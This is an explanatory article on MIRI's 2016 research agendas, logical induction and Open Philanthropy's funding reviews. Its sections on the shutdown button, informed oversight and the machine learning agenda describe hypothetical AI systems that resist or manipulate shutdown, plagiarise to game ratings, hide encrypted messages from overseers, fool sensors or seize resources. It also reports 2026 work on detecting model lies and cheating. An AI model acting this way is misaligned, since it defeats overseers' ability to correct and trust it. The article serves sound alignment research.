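# MIRI's 2016 research strategy: agent foundations and the machine learning agenda

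## What was MIRI's agent foundations agenda?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2013 it announced a shift from outreach to technical research. In MIRI (2016), a public question-and-answer session, a staff member estimated that it did roughly six hours of research for each hour of outreach. Nate Soares, who had joined as a researcher in 2014, became executive director in June 2015. The research team grew from three people to six over 2015, according to MIRI (2017).

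MIRI studies how to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds humans at reasoning across most domains. Aligning an AI system means making it reliably pursue what its operators intend. MIRI's researchers did not expect AGI to be aligned by default. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to take resources that people are using and to resist attempts to correct it, even without malice or a desire for power.

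*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the research programme that followed from this worry. The paper was originally called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. An update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* explains that MIRI renamed it in July 2016 to help readers distinguish it from a machine learning agenda that MIRI was about to pursue in parallel. An "agent" here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The programme has three parts: designing agents that reliably pursue whatever goal they have, keeping them correctable when their designers have made mistakes, and giving them the right goal. Most of the questions that looked answerable in 2014 were in the first part.

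### Highly reliable agent designs

In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein use the case to argue that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about a system that can find strategies its designers never imagined. Developers also need to know exactly what problem the system is solving, and why they should expect this system to solve it. The second question has to wait for a working design, but the first can be studied beforehand, and the agenda splits it into four topics.

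Realistic world-models is the study of how an agent can learn about, and pursue goals in, a world that contains the agent itself. In the standard idealisation, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, a predictor outside the environment receives one bit at a time and favours the simplest program that fits the bits so far. A real computer is part of the environment it predicts, and nobody had worked out what replaces Solomonoff's scheme in that case. The agent also has to connect its goals to its world-model. For example, an agent told to make diamond, defined as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms, has to find the carbon atoms in a model that may be written in terms of quantum physics.

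Decision theory studies what makes an action the best one available. A deterministic program will take only one action, so "what would happen if it did otherwise" needs a definition. The agenda's example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Each player gains by defecting if the other's move stays fixed, yet both do better when both cooperate than when both defect. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defection, although the copy is bound to make the same move. Stipulating that identical copies move together is easy, but it is much less clear how to treat the same algorithm written in another programming language, or an opponent that matches the agent 98% of the time.

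Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic settles but that a reasoner has not had time to work out. Someone may know every part of a Rube Goldberg machine and still not know which of two chutes the ball will come out of, because tracing the mechanism takes too long. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this state because it assumes a reasoner knows all the consequences of what it knows.

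Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about the behaviour of an agent smarter than oneself, such as one's own successor. An agent cannot evaluate a smarter successor by computing each of its moves in advance, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. An agent that relies on formal proof also cannot certify a successor that uses the same formal system by proving that their shared reasoning is sound. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency.

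### Error tolerance and value specification

Error tolerance covers work on keeping a system safe when its design or goal contains mistakes. The toy problem is to design a system that switches itself off when someone presses a shutdown button, but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. If shutdown scores worse than carrying on, the system gains by preventing the press, and if shutdown scores better, it gains by getting someone to press the button. Adding a penalty for deception does not obviously help, because a capable system could look for forms of manipulation that the technical definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and Fallenstein wanted reasoning that creates no such incentives, which they called corrigible reasoning.

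Value specification covers work on giving a system the right goal. A system told to cure cancer might steal resources and kidnap test subjects because its instructions left out the rest of what people meant. Making the system clever enough to work out what they meant is not sufficient, because it could understand their intent without acting on it, just as people understand that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. The agenda therefore includes research on systems that learn values from examples. If the examples label happy humans as good, however, the simplest rule that fits them may favour human-shaped machines with smiling faces, so the system needs a way to notice such ambiguities and ask about them.

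### The case for starting with theory

The main argument is that developers need a principled account of how a system reasons before they can trust it with a goal. Soares and Fallenstein compare the problem to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described the ideal solution: build the tree of all possible continuations and work backwards from the ends. Nobody can build the full tree, but a programmer who understands it can see what a practical chess program approximates and why a given shortcut might be good. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent for general intelligence. Without it, they thought, developers would be judging powerful systems by tests and intuition.

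MIRI also looked for problems that allowed immediate progress, received little attention elsewhere, and bore on alignment more than on AI in general. It left out program verification, which it considered crucial, because that topic already had an active research community. Finally, the work had to be something that could not safely be left to later AI systems. An AI system with poor vision could still help its makers improve computer vision, but a system with an incentive to deceive them would be a poor choice to help remove that incentive.

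Soares and Fallenstein expected the theory to help whether smarter-than-human systems arrived in ten years or a hundred. They picked problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face, so the work did not depend on how such a system was built. But a result about every possible design may reveal little about the design somebody actually builds, and they accepted that work done so early might prove irrelevant. Their priorities also fit the view, which they do not spell out, that the least understood problems should come first because they are likely to need the most work.

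Decision theory and logical uncertainty sound like general AI research, so work on them could help anyone build more capable systems. Soares and Fallenstein granted part of this objection but replied that capability may not need the theory at all. Causal reasoning that fails when an agent faces a copy of itself might still be good enough to produce a smarter-than-human system. Ordinary AI research would then never be forced to repair the flaw, and the system would arrive before anyone knew how to align it. The strength of this argument depends on whether one can align a system without a theory of its reasoning. Soares said in MIRI's question session that he and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, seemed to disagree on this point, and that it was a central reason they worked on different projects.

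Soares was aiming at systems that reason in a principled and understandable way. People sometimes took the programme for an attempt to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe, but he rejected that description and doubted that developers would be able to prove anything substantial about how well an AGI would work in practice.

### Logical induction

The agenda's main result of 2016 was about logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave a method for assigning probabilities to every statement in a formal language and improving them over time. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016), a post introducing the subject to mathematicians, opens with the problem of guessing the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi. A sensible person who has to bet would give each of the ten digits about a 10% chance. But these probabilities break the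 laws of probability, which require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1+1=2" logically implies that it is a 7, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2 without computing anything.

MIRI's researchers already had one algorithm that recognized patterns in what is provable, for instance that a program cannot output both 3 and 4 on the same run. They had another that recognized statistical patterns, such as the apparent randomness of pi's digits. In MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), Soares recalled that the two seemed surprisingly incompatible. Scott Garrabrant found logical induction while trying to capture both kinds of pattern at once.

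The method treats probabilities as prices. Each statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner has to buy and sell at the prices it posts. A price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Meanwhile a slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved statements. The traders are programs. On day $n$ a trader may compute for a time that is at most polynomial in $n$, after which it places orders that can depend on all prices so far. To value the trader's holdings, one considers every assignment of true and false that the theorems published so far do not rule out, and works out what the holdings are worth under each. This gives the set

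$$\left\{ \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n) \right\}$$

where $T_i$ is the trade on day $i$, $\overline{\mathbb{P}}$ is the sequence of prices, $D_n$ is the list of theorems on day $n$, and $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$ is the collection of assignments still open. A trader exploits the market if this set has a floor but no ceiling. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Put informally, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, do, no polynomial-time strategy with finite risk tolerance can earn unbounded profits.

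Suppose a market always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. By the end of day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, which is the most it can lose. From day 10 onwards every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents on each one and keeps buying. The market fails the criterion because the trader's profit grows without limit while its possible loss is bounded.

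A similar argument applies to an endless series of claims that particular, extremely distant digits of pi are 7s, if no efficient method predicts those digits. If the market kept pricing such claims at 6 cents, a trader could buy one, wait until the theorem prover had settled it, and buy another. A hundred purchases would cost $6 and bring in about $10. Because the trader never holds more than one unsettled share, its risk stays bounded while its winnings grow. At 15 cents, it would profit by selling. Prices for these claims must therefore approach 10 cents, and each claim's price stays near there until enough computation has been done to move it towards $0 or $1.

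To find such prices, the paper's algorithm lists all the polynomial-time traders, caps their losses, and combines them with shrinking weights into one large trader. Each day it then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing. The search would fail if traders could switch abruptly between buying and selling. For example, if a statement is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, and a trader buys it below 50 cents and sells it from 50 cents upwards, the market can't settle at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to vary continuously with prices, so a trader that goes from buying to selling must pass through a price at which it does neither. The same requirement lets the algorithm hold accurate probabilities about its own probabilities without paradox, so this result on logical uncertainty also helped with Vingean reflection.

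The paper lists seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning of this kind, and the algorithm has twelve of them. Only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, were built in. The paper proves that the other ten follow, which is the best evidence that the criterion captures something real about good reasoning. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, wrote in MIRI's review of 2016 that the work was possibly the institute's most significant technical result to date. Outside MIRI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the paper important, but reviewers for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, had been unimpressed by the preliminary results that led to it.

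The algorithm has severe limits, most of which "Logical Induction" acknowledges. It is far too slow to use. Its guarantees concern only the long run, so the market would still satisfy the criterion if every price were set to zero on day 23. No computable rule can say how long to wait before the price of a given theorem comes close to $1, because such a rule would make it possible to decide which statements are provable. A user cannot direct the algorithm to concentrate on one question that matters for a decision. The decision theory problem also requires sensible answers about what would follow if a false statement were true, and the algorithm does not guarantee them.

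Logical induction also doesn't address what goal a system should have. Soares counted it as serious progress on two or perhaps three of the five open problems he had named a year earlier, and it made him more confident in MIRI's way of working. But he said in the same question session that it was "not a tool for aligning AI systems on the object level". He called it one step towards understanding good reasoning, and not terribly useful in isolation.

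## Why did MIRI add a machine learning agenda in 2016?

MIRI decided to put about half its research effort into a new programme before it had published logical induction. Jessica Taylor, a researcher who had joined the year before, announced the programme on MIRI's blog on 4 May 2016. It concerned advanced systems built with machine learning, in which a program learns from data or feedback instead of following rules written by a programmer. The paper describing the programme, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, followed on 27 July. MIRI abbreviates the title as AAMLS, but "the machine learning agenda" is plainer. The agenda's eight problems fall mainly under error tolerance and value specification, which MIRI had so far given less time than ideal reasoning.

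### Who moved to the new agenda

Taylor wrote in May that "half of MIRI's team" (herself, LaVictoire and Critch) would spend most of its time on the new agenda for at least a year. In the July post that accompanied the paper, Rob Bensinger, MIRI's research communications manager, described the commitment as "about half of our time". The two amounts differ. For example, if three out of six researchers spend four-fifths of their time on a project, it gets 40% of the team's total time.

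Soares's strategy update of 5 August, also on MIRI's blog, closes some of the gap by adding two names to the machine learning side: Stuart Armstrong, an associate based at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Ryan Carey, due to start as an assistant research fellow in September. Nobody at MIRI seems to have thought the difference important. Bensinger again wrote "half of our research team" in the August newsletter, and Soares wrote of half the time in his fundraising post of 16 September.

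Soares listed Benya Fallenstein, Kaya Fallenstein, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen as working on agent foundations. He and Yudkowsky would divide their time between research and writing. The two groups were not strictly separate, since Taylor and Critch also co-authored "Logical Induction". The next two research fellows due to arrive, Demski and Mihály Bárász, both leaned towards agent foundations. Malo Bourgon therefore said in MIRI's question session on 12 October (MIRI 2016) that he hoped the next couple of hires after them would work on machine learning.

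### The reasons for the split

The 2014 agenda did not specify what kind of system an AGI would be. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple artificial neurons, had been advancing quickly, and Taylor thought this progress suggested that fairly simple methods could be very powerful and general. In her announcement, she therefore asked a narrower question: what if techniques similar in character to existing machine learning succeed in creating AGI?

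In a 2016 talk, which MIRI later posted as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor listed three assumptions behind the agenda: future AI systems would probably look like more powerful versions of existing ones, AGI would probably arrive within a couple of decades, and it was a good idea to build task-directed AI, which carries out limited tasks it is given and does not try to optimize the world at large. Taylor was not confident that all three were true, but she wanted AI researchers to take this scenario about as seriously as the most probable alternatives. She added that someone who doubted the first assumption could still find the work worthwhile, because the machine learning parts of the problem were easier to study at the time and later developments were unlikely to make them irrelevant.

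This also explains why MIRI moved only half its effort to the machine learning agenda. In October, Taylor described three ways to cope with not knowing which kind of AI will come first. Researchers can look for ideas that apply to many kinds of system, concentrate on the kinds that look most promising, or work out what good reasoning is and design algorithms from that. She said MIRI was doing all three. The machine learning agenda mostly follows the second approach, and agent foundations mostly follows the third. Bensinger had written in July that alignment would be much harder without a formal theory of reliable reasoning, so MIRI did not want to drop agent foundations.

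The short timescale shaped the agenda more than is apparent from the paper. According to an answer in the October session, the agenda's designers had considered what research they would do if they knew that the technology for AGI would exist in about 20 years and would resemble deep learning. The answer is unsigned in the surviving copies, but Taylor was the only listed participant who had helped write the agenda. She also agreed with the Open Philanthropy Project that transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, had a more than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Though far from a prediction, a one-in-ten chance of having so little time could justify a separate plan, and task-directed AI suited one. Taylor hoped that a system of limited ambition would be enough to prevent a global catastrophe, after which people could build more ambitious systems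 under less time pressure.

MIRI also wanted to encourage machine learning researchers to work on alignment. Soares wrote in August that this was "one of several reasons" for the agenda. Taylor expected the new problems to suit collaboration better than logical uncertainty or game theory, because they were more obviously connected to mainstream AI. In June, researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and other institutions had published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of safety problems that people could study in existing machine learning systems. Bensinger said in an October Q&A that rising interest at OpenAI and Google made it more valuable to build bridges between machine learning and alignment research. He also thought that extra money for leading AI research was bringing AGI closer, which was another reason to do work that would be useful if AGI came soon.

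### Was it a change of strategy?

In August Soares called the split "the biggest update to our research plans". In October, when a questioner remarked that MIRI's strategy had changed dramatically, he replied that he didn't think it had changed much in the past year. He said the strategy was still to "do research that we think others won't do", and he described the new agenda as a natural result of hiring people with their own views. He, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein had drafted the 2014 agenda when they were MIRI's only full-time researchers. Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch then joined and wrote their own. Some of it reflected evidence from the previous two years, some covered older problems that the first agenda had left out, and the rest came from differences of intuition.

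The August and October statements are compatible if "research plans" means what MIRI works on and "strategy" means how it chooses that work. But in October Soares also said that the research priorities he had named a year earlier were largely unchanged. This is harder to reconcile with his August post, which made error tolerance and value specification "much higher priorities" for the year and Vingean reflection a lower one.

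The agenda came only partly from new staff. Taylor credited Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano with seeding many of its initial ideas, and Yudkowsky co-wrote the paper. But hiring the new staff clearly gave MIRI people who wanted to work on those ideas.

The idea of running two programmes at once was at least a year old. In MIRI's summer 2015 fundraiser, Soares (2015) described what the institute could do at five levels of funding. At the highest level, $6 million, it would begin building "an entirely new AI alignment research team" to work in parallel with the existing one. He wrote that the current agenda was not the only possible approach and that he would be thrilled to have a second team try a different one. The fundraiser raised $631,957, about a tenth of the $6 million. MIRI later created its second programme by dividing its existing team of six.

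### The neglectedness objection

MIRI justified its existence largely by doing research that others would not do. Machine learning was the busiest part of AI, and one questioner in October asked why MIRI was moving towards it.

Taylor replied that the particular topics in the agenda were still quite neglected. Most AI researchers try to build practical systems, while she and her colleagues supposed that somebody already had an extremely powerful learning system and tried to work out how to get a given result from it safely. She accepted that others might eventually have studied some of these topics, though perhaps much later, but thought other considerations outweighed this. If AGI came soon, the world would have done less safety research by then, so work aimed at that case was more neglected than it looked. Machine learning systems are also concrete and therefore easy to think about, and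 good early work could give other researchers something to build on.

She also had a reason that did not depend on neglect. She said she would find it quite difficult to think about alignment without thinking about how to train a learning system to do good things using feedback. On this view, a theorist who ignores machine learning leaves out a large part of the problem.

The reply is convincing for 2016, when few people worked on these questions, but weaker as a long-term case for MIRI doing the work. The agenda was partly meant to attract machine learning researchers, and the more of them it attracted, the less MIRI would be needed. Soares accepted the general point, saying in the same session that he would think MIRI less important if he became convinced that academia and industry would fill the gaps by default.

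### Open Philanthropy's review

The Open Philanthropy Project, MIRI's largest institutional funder, doubted the agent foundations agenda and was unsure about the new machine learning agenda. Open Philanthropy was a joint initiative of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2016 it considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy found the research hard to judge, so it asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months.

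All five concerned highly reliable agent designs. *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* presented the two earlier algorithms that had led Garrabrant to logical induction because they seemed incompatible. *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Kosoy, also dealt with logical uncertainty. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about getting a theorem prover to reason about proofs in its own system. The fifth was logical induction, which nobody had yet written up. MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, the funder's programme officer for AI risk.

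Four technical advisers took part: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

The advisers generally did not believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing the risks of advanced AI. Some thought solutions would help but would be hard to reach. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Taylor and her colleagues had designed the machine learning agenda for almost exactly that case. The overlap may not be a coincidence, because all four advisers had contributed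 to the thinking behind the new agenda. Taylor's May announcement thanked Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt for discussion and Christiano for ideas. But neither she nor Soares gave the funder's doubts as a reason for the split.

The reviewers mostly found the progress technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The sample was not representative, however. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional hire would contribute, and had avoided older papers that might have involved Christiano.

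It granted $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. It was uncertain of its own judgement because few people were qualified to assess the research, and because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It also gave MIRI credit for describing the alignment problem early and in detail, and for bringing people into the field.

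Open Philanthropy did not review the machine learning agenda thoroughly because very little work on it existed. Open Philanthropy thought it might later rate that work more highly than agent foundations, but suspected that MIRI would have less of an advantage in research that overlapped with ordinary machine learning. It also noted that only Taylor had much hands-on experience in the field. It planned a deeper reassessment after two years. To renew its support then, it would probably need a stronger case for the relevance of agent foundations, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

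### Soares's reply and predictions

MIRI's (2016) grant announcement called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. Soares (2016) responded at greater length in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He agreed that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was particularly compelling alone, but argued that their value lay in the difficulty of combining them.

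Soares attributed the disagreement about relevance partly to the question of whether alignment requires a theory of the system's reasoning, on which he and Christiano also differed. He was also more optimistic than the advisers that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people built first. One adviser had offered double Q-learning as an example of good research. Q-learning trains a system by estimating how much reward each action will bring, and double Q-learning corrects its tendency to overestimate. He agreed that such work was worth doing, but he expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

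Before the reviews, Nick Beckstead, who led the grant investigation, invited Soares to predict their results. Soares gave percentages for how the outside reviewers would rate each paper, but warned that he had not thought hard about the numbers.

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressive |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 35% | 57% | 8% | Unimpressive, with faults in the proofs |
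| Optimal Predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Proof-Producing Reflection | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |

The overall results were close to what he expected, with two exceptions. The paper he thought second least likely to earn a "good" was the one that impressed its outside reviewer. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called "Asymptotic Convergence" incorrect, but one reviewer said that problems in its proofs meant the results could not be established as written. The reviewer suspected that the proofs could be fixed with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the main proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications.

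MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than the reviewers had time for. If so, a poor review is weak evidence against the research. But the prediction gives an outsider no reason to think the research was good, so Open Philanthropy was still looking for a qualified judge who was impressed by MIRI's work.

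### The 2016 fundraiser and the 2017 grant

MIRI needed money to staff both agendas. In the fundraising post from MIRI (2016), Soares put the year's budget at about $1.75 million, up from $950,000 in 2014, and counted seven technical research staff. He planned to expand the team to between 13 and 17, at a cost of $3–4 million a year. If a team of that size were split equally, each agenda would have about as many people as MIRI then employed for both.

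The fundraiser's basic target was $750,000, but 251 donors had given only $589,248 when it closed on 31 October. In its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), MIRI guessed that the shortfall arose because it had replaced its usual summer and winter drives with a single one in the autumn, and many donors were probably waiting for the end of the year. As of mid-November, the Open Philanthropy grant made up nearly 30% of MIRI's 2016 revenue, and MIRI expected to take on new researchers much more slowly without the missing donations. Donors filled the gap by 22 December.

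Open Philanthropy changed its mind sooner than it had planned. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a $3.75 million award in October 2017, spread over three years. The $1.25 million a year was not far below the sum it had rejected in 2016. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), this was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and the increase depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere.

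Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. First, a machine learning researcher it considered outstanding, who was interested in AI safety, had written a very positive review of logical induction. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had found nobody of comparable standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. Second, it had made several more grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like an outsized endorsement. Most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the research, but it now saw a much stronger case that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. Logical induction came from agent foundations, and Open Philanthropy mentioned no results from the machine learning agenda.

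## What did the machine learning agenda propose to solve?

The machine learning agenda assumes that advanced AI will resemble existing learning systems. In the talk that MIRI posted, Taylor explained that she therefore took tasks on which those systems were already improving, supposed that their scores would keep rising, and asked what would go wrong. For example, if a program rewarded for points in a video game finds a glitch that yields a very high score, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game its programmers care about. A more capable program is more likely to find the glitch.

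*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) organized the agenda around value specification (choosing the right objective for a system) and error tolerance (avoiding harm when that objective is slightly wrong). Its example is a system that plans research on Parkinson's disease. The operators might welcome a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but not a plan to fill the world with robotic laboratories that work quickly and damage the biosphere. If the objective specifies only the cure, the system has no reason to prefer the first plan.

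Taylor was thinking of task-directed systems, with jobs such as building a million houses or curing cancer. People would help clarify the task and check the plans, while the AI did most of the intellectual work. She wanted such a system to need little more computing power than an unsafe competitor. Any solution also had to keep working as systems became more capable, which ruled out safeguards that relied on a system never discovering some fact. Taylor and her co-authors had very strong guarantees in mind, such as a system making no significant mistakes after a certain period.

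In MIRI's July post, Bensinger grouped three of the agenda's eight problems together because solving them would make a system safer by limiting its autonomy.

### Asking people and imitating them

Inductive ambiguity identification is the problem of getting a learning system to detect when its training data are consistent with more than one label for a new case. In the example from Taylor's May announcement for MIRI, the training photographs show tanks only on cloudy days and scenes without tanks only on sunny days. A classifier can fit these photographs perfectly by detecting only the weather. Given a photograph of a tank on a sunny day, it should detect that the training photographs are consistent with either label and refer the question to a person.

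An existing method called "Knows What It Knows" learning does this by keeping every hypothesis that has fitted the data so far. It answers only when the remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks for the right label, which rules some of them out. For simple sets of hypotheses, it can with high probability avoid every serious error while asking a limited number of questions. But this works only if one of the hypotheses is correct, and the real world is more complicated than any hypothesis a computer can hold.

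Taylor was trying to use a weaker assumption. Let $P(f)$ be the true probability of a labelling rule $f$, and $Q(f)$ the probability that the system assigns to it. She required only that $Q(f) \ge P(f)/k$ for every rule. If $k = 10$, for example, the system may underestimate a rule's probability by at most a factor of ten. Early results suggested that a system could avoid catastrophic mistakes under this assumption in at least some settings.

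Robust human imitation goes further by making the system's whole goal to do what a trusted person would do if given time to think. In one common training method, one program produces imitations, such as drawings, and a second program tries to tell them from human work. If the second program is less capable than the first, the first can put very unhuman things into its drawings that are too subtle for the second to notice. Imitation may also be inefficient for hard jobs. To imitate an engineer designing a new jet engine, a system might need a detailed model of the engineer's psychology, which could be harder to learn than engineering.

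### Informed oversight

Informed oversight is less restrictive because the system chooses its own actions, which a person then rates. The problem is to make sure the person knows enough to rate them accurately.

Suppose a system writes stories and receives a reader's rating as its reward. Its best original story earns 5 out of 10. A reworded copy of an obscure novel earns 9, because the reader sees only the text and thinks it is original. The reader would give the copy 0 if they knew it was copied, but training uses the rating they actually gave, so the system learns to copy. This can happen even if the reader is at least as intelligent as the system, because detecting the copy may require searching every book the system could have used, when the system needed only one.

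Sometimes a search would not help either. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that draws cats and hides an encrypted message in the parts of the image file that would normally be random. Without the key, even a very clever overseer has no effective way to tell the message from noise.

Paul Christiano, who named the problem, suggested training the system to produce a report along with each action. A truthful report on a story would have to name the works that the story copies or refers to, even when this ruins the story's score. The reader could then compare the story with those works instead of searching a library for its source. But if the story's rating is the only reward, the system does best by leaving its source out, so it needs a separate reward for informative reports. This brings back part of the original problem, because a reader who cannot find the source of a plagiarized story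 will also struggle to see that a list of sources is incomplete. It was also not known what form a general report should take. A list of sources can expose plagiarism but not a hidden message, and a report designed to expose either one may not reveal an offence that nobody has thought of.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an experiment with something close to this separate reward. The researchers gave a language model a second role, the observer, which shares the ordinary assistant's internal computation. They trained the observer only to answer questions about the assistant accurately, and checked its answers against samples of what the assistant did. They then tested whether it could detect lies, flattery and cheating on coding tasks. On average, the observer ranked a random case of misbehaviour above a random innocent one 90.7% of the time, against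 82.8% for a more capable outside model that read only the transcripts and 50% for guessing. Two larger models that learned from the same data without access to the assistant's internals scored below 70%, which suggests that the access matters.

This is progress on getting truthful reports, but the researchers tested only one assistant and did not try models with implanted hidden objectives. They also advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because it could learn to evade the observer. In 2016 the reports were meant to help people reward the system correctly during training, and that part of the problem remains open.

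Other forms of oversight are also at an early stage. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in experiments were more accurate when two advisers debated than when the judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. However, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical, with limited testing at scale. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

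### Systems that act on their own

The other five problems concern systems that pursue goals in the world when nobody can check each step.

Generalizable environmental goals are goals about the world itself rather than about sensor readings. In Taylor's May example, the goal is to put a strawberry in the room. If the reward depends on what the camera shows, the system gets the same reward for a convincing fake as for a real strawberry. Adding sensors makes this kind of deception harder, but a sufficiently capable system might fool all of them at once.

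Taylor and her co-authors sketched a remedy in which the system learns a compressed description of the world that is good at predicting future observations. Its reward depends on how close the current description is to that of a room with real food in it. A photograph of a strawberry may look like a real one at first, but moving the camera would reveal the difference, so the two should have different descriptions. This fails if the system unplugs the camera and feeds itself a perfect simulation, because all its later observations will match those of a real strawberry. They suggested requiring the description to change slowly. Just before entering the simulation, the system could still have found out that the room was empty, so its description should differ from that of a room with food, and a slowly changing description would keep that difference after the simulation began. They had not yet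 formalized or tested the idea.

Conservative concepts exclude odd cases that technically fit. A system that has studied 100 burritos and must make more might produce extremely small ones, which are cheaper and still count as burritos. But the concept cannot be as narrow as possible, because a system that accepts only exact copies of the 100 examples may be unable to make anything. Bensinger contrasted this approach with ambiguity identification by imagining a cooking robot that finds the fridge understocked and considers cooking the cat. A robot that identifies ambiguities asks whether cats are food, while a conservative robot assumes they are not.

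Impact measures penalize a system for side effects. A system that builds a house for a homeless family should not strip the neighbours' houses for materials, and its designers cannot list every such harm in advance. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had proposed comparing the predicted state of the world if the system acts with the state if it does nothing, and penalizing the difference. But the family's life in its new home is also a difference, so the system could lower its penalty by building the house and keeping the family out. Taylor and colleagues suggested exempting the consequences of achieving the goal. They admitted that this rule is imperfect, since a badly designed house might later collapse and the collapse would be exempt too.

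Averting instrumental incentives means removing the reasons that most goals give a system to acquire resources, deceive its operators or resist shutdown. Some researchers proposed making the system uncertain about its goal, so that it would defer to people to learn what the goal is. Taylor and colleagues objected that the incentives would return as soon as the system became confident in the wrong goal. If it became confident that people value only the sensation of pleasure, it would have reason to gather resources and put as many people as possible on opiates.

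The remaining problem, mild optimization, is to build a system that pursues its goal without trying too hard. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI system asked to paint one car pink. It should paint the car and stop, rather than keep working for tiny improvements in its score. An impact measure limits how much a system changes the world, whereas mild optimization limits how much effort it puts into reaching its goal. Taylor wanted mild optimization partly as a backup, in case the impact measure had left something out.

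### Quantilizers

A simple way to make a system less ambitious is to give it a target and let it accept any plan that meets the target. But a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips, with a 99.9% chance of success, might first consider making as many as physically possible. That plan could easily meet the target, so the system would adopt it.

Taylor had proposed a different method, the quantilizer, in a paper that MIRI announced in November 2015. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, $\gamma$. For example, $\gamma(a)$ might be the probability that a person takes action $a$. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, meaning how well it expects each to serve its stated goal. It keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution and picks an action from it at random, in proportion to $\gamma$. With $q = 0.01$, it behaves like a person on the best 1%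 of occasions.

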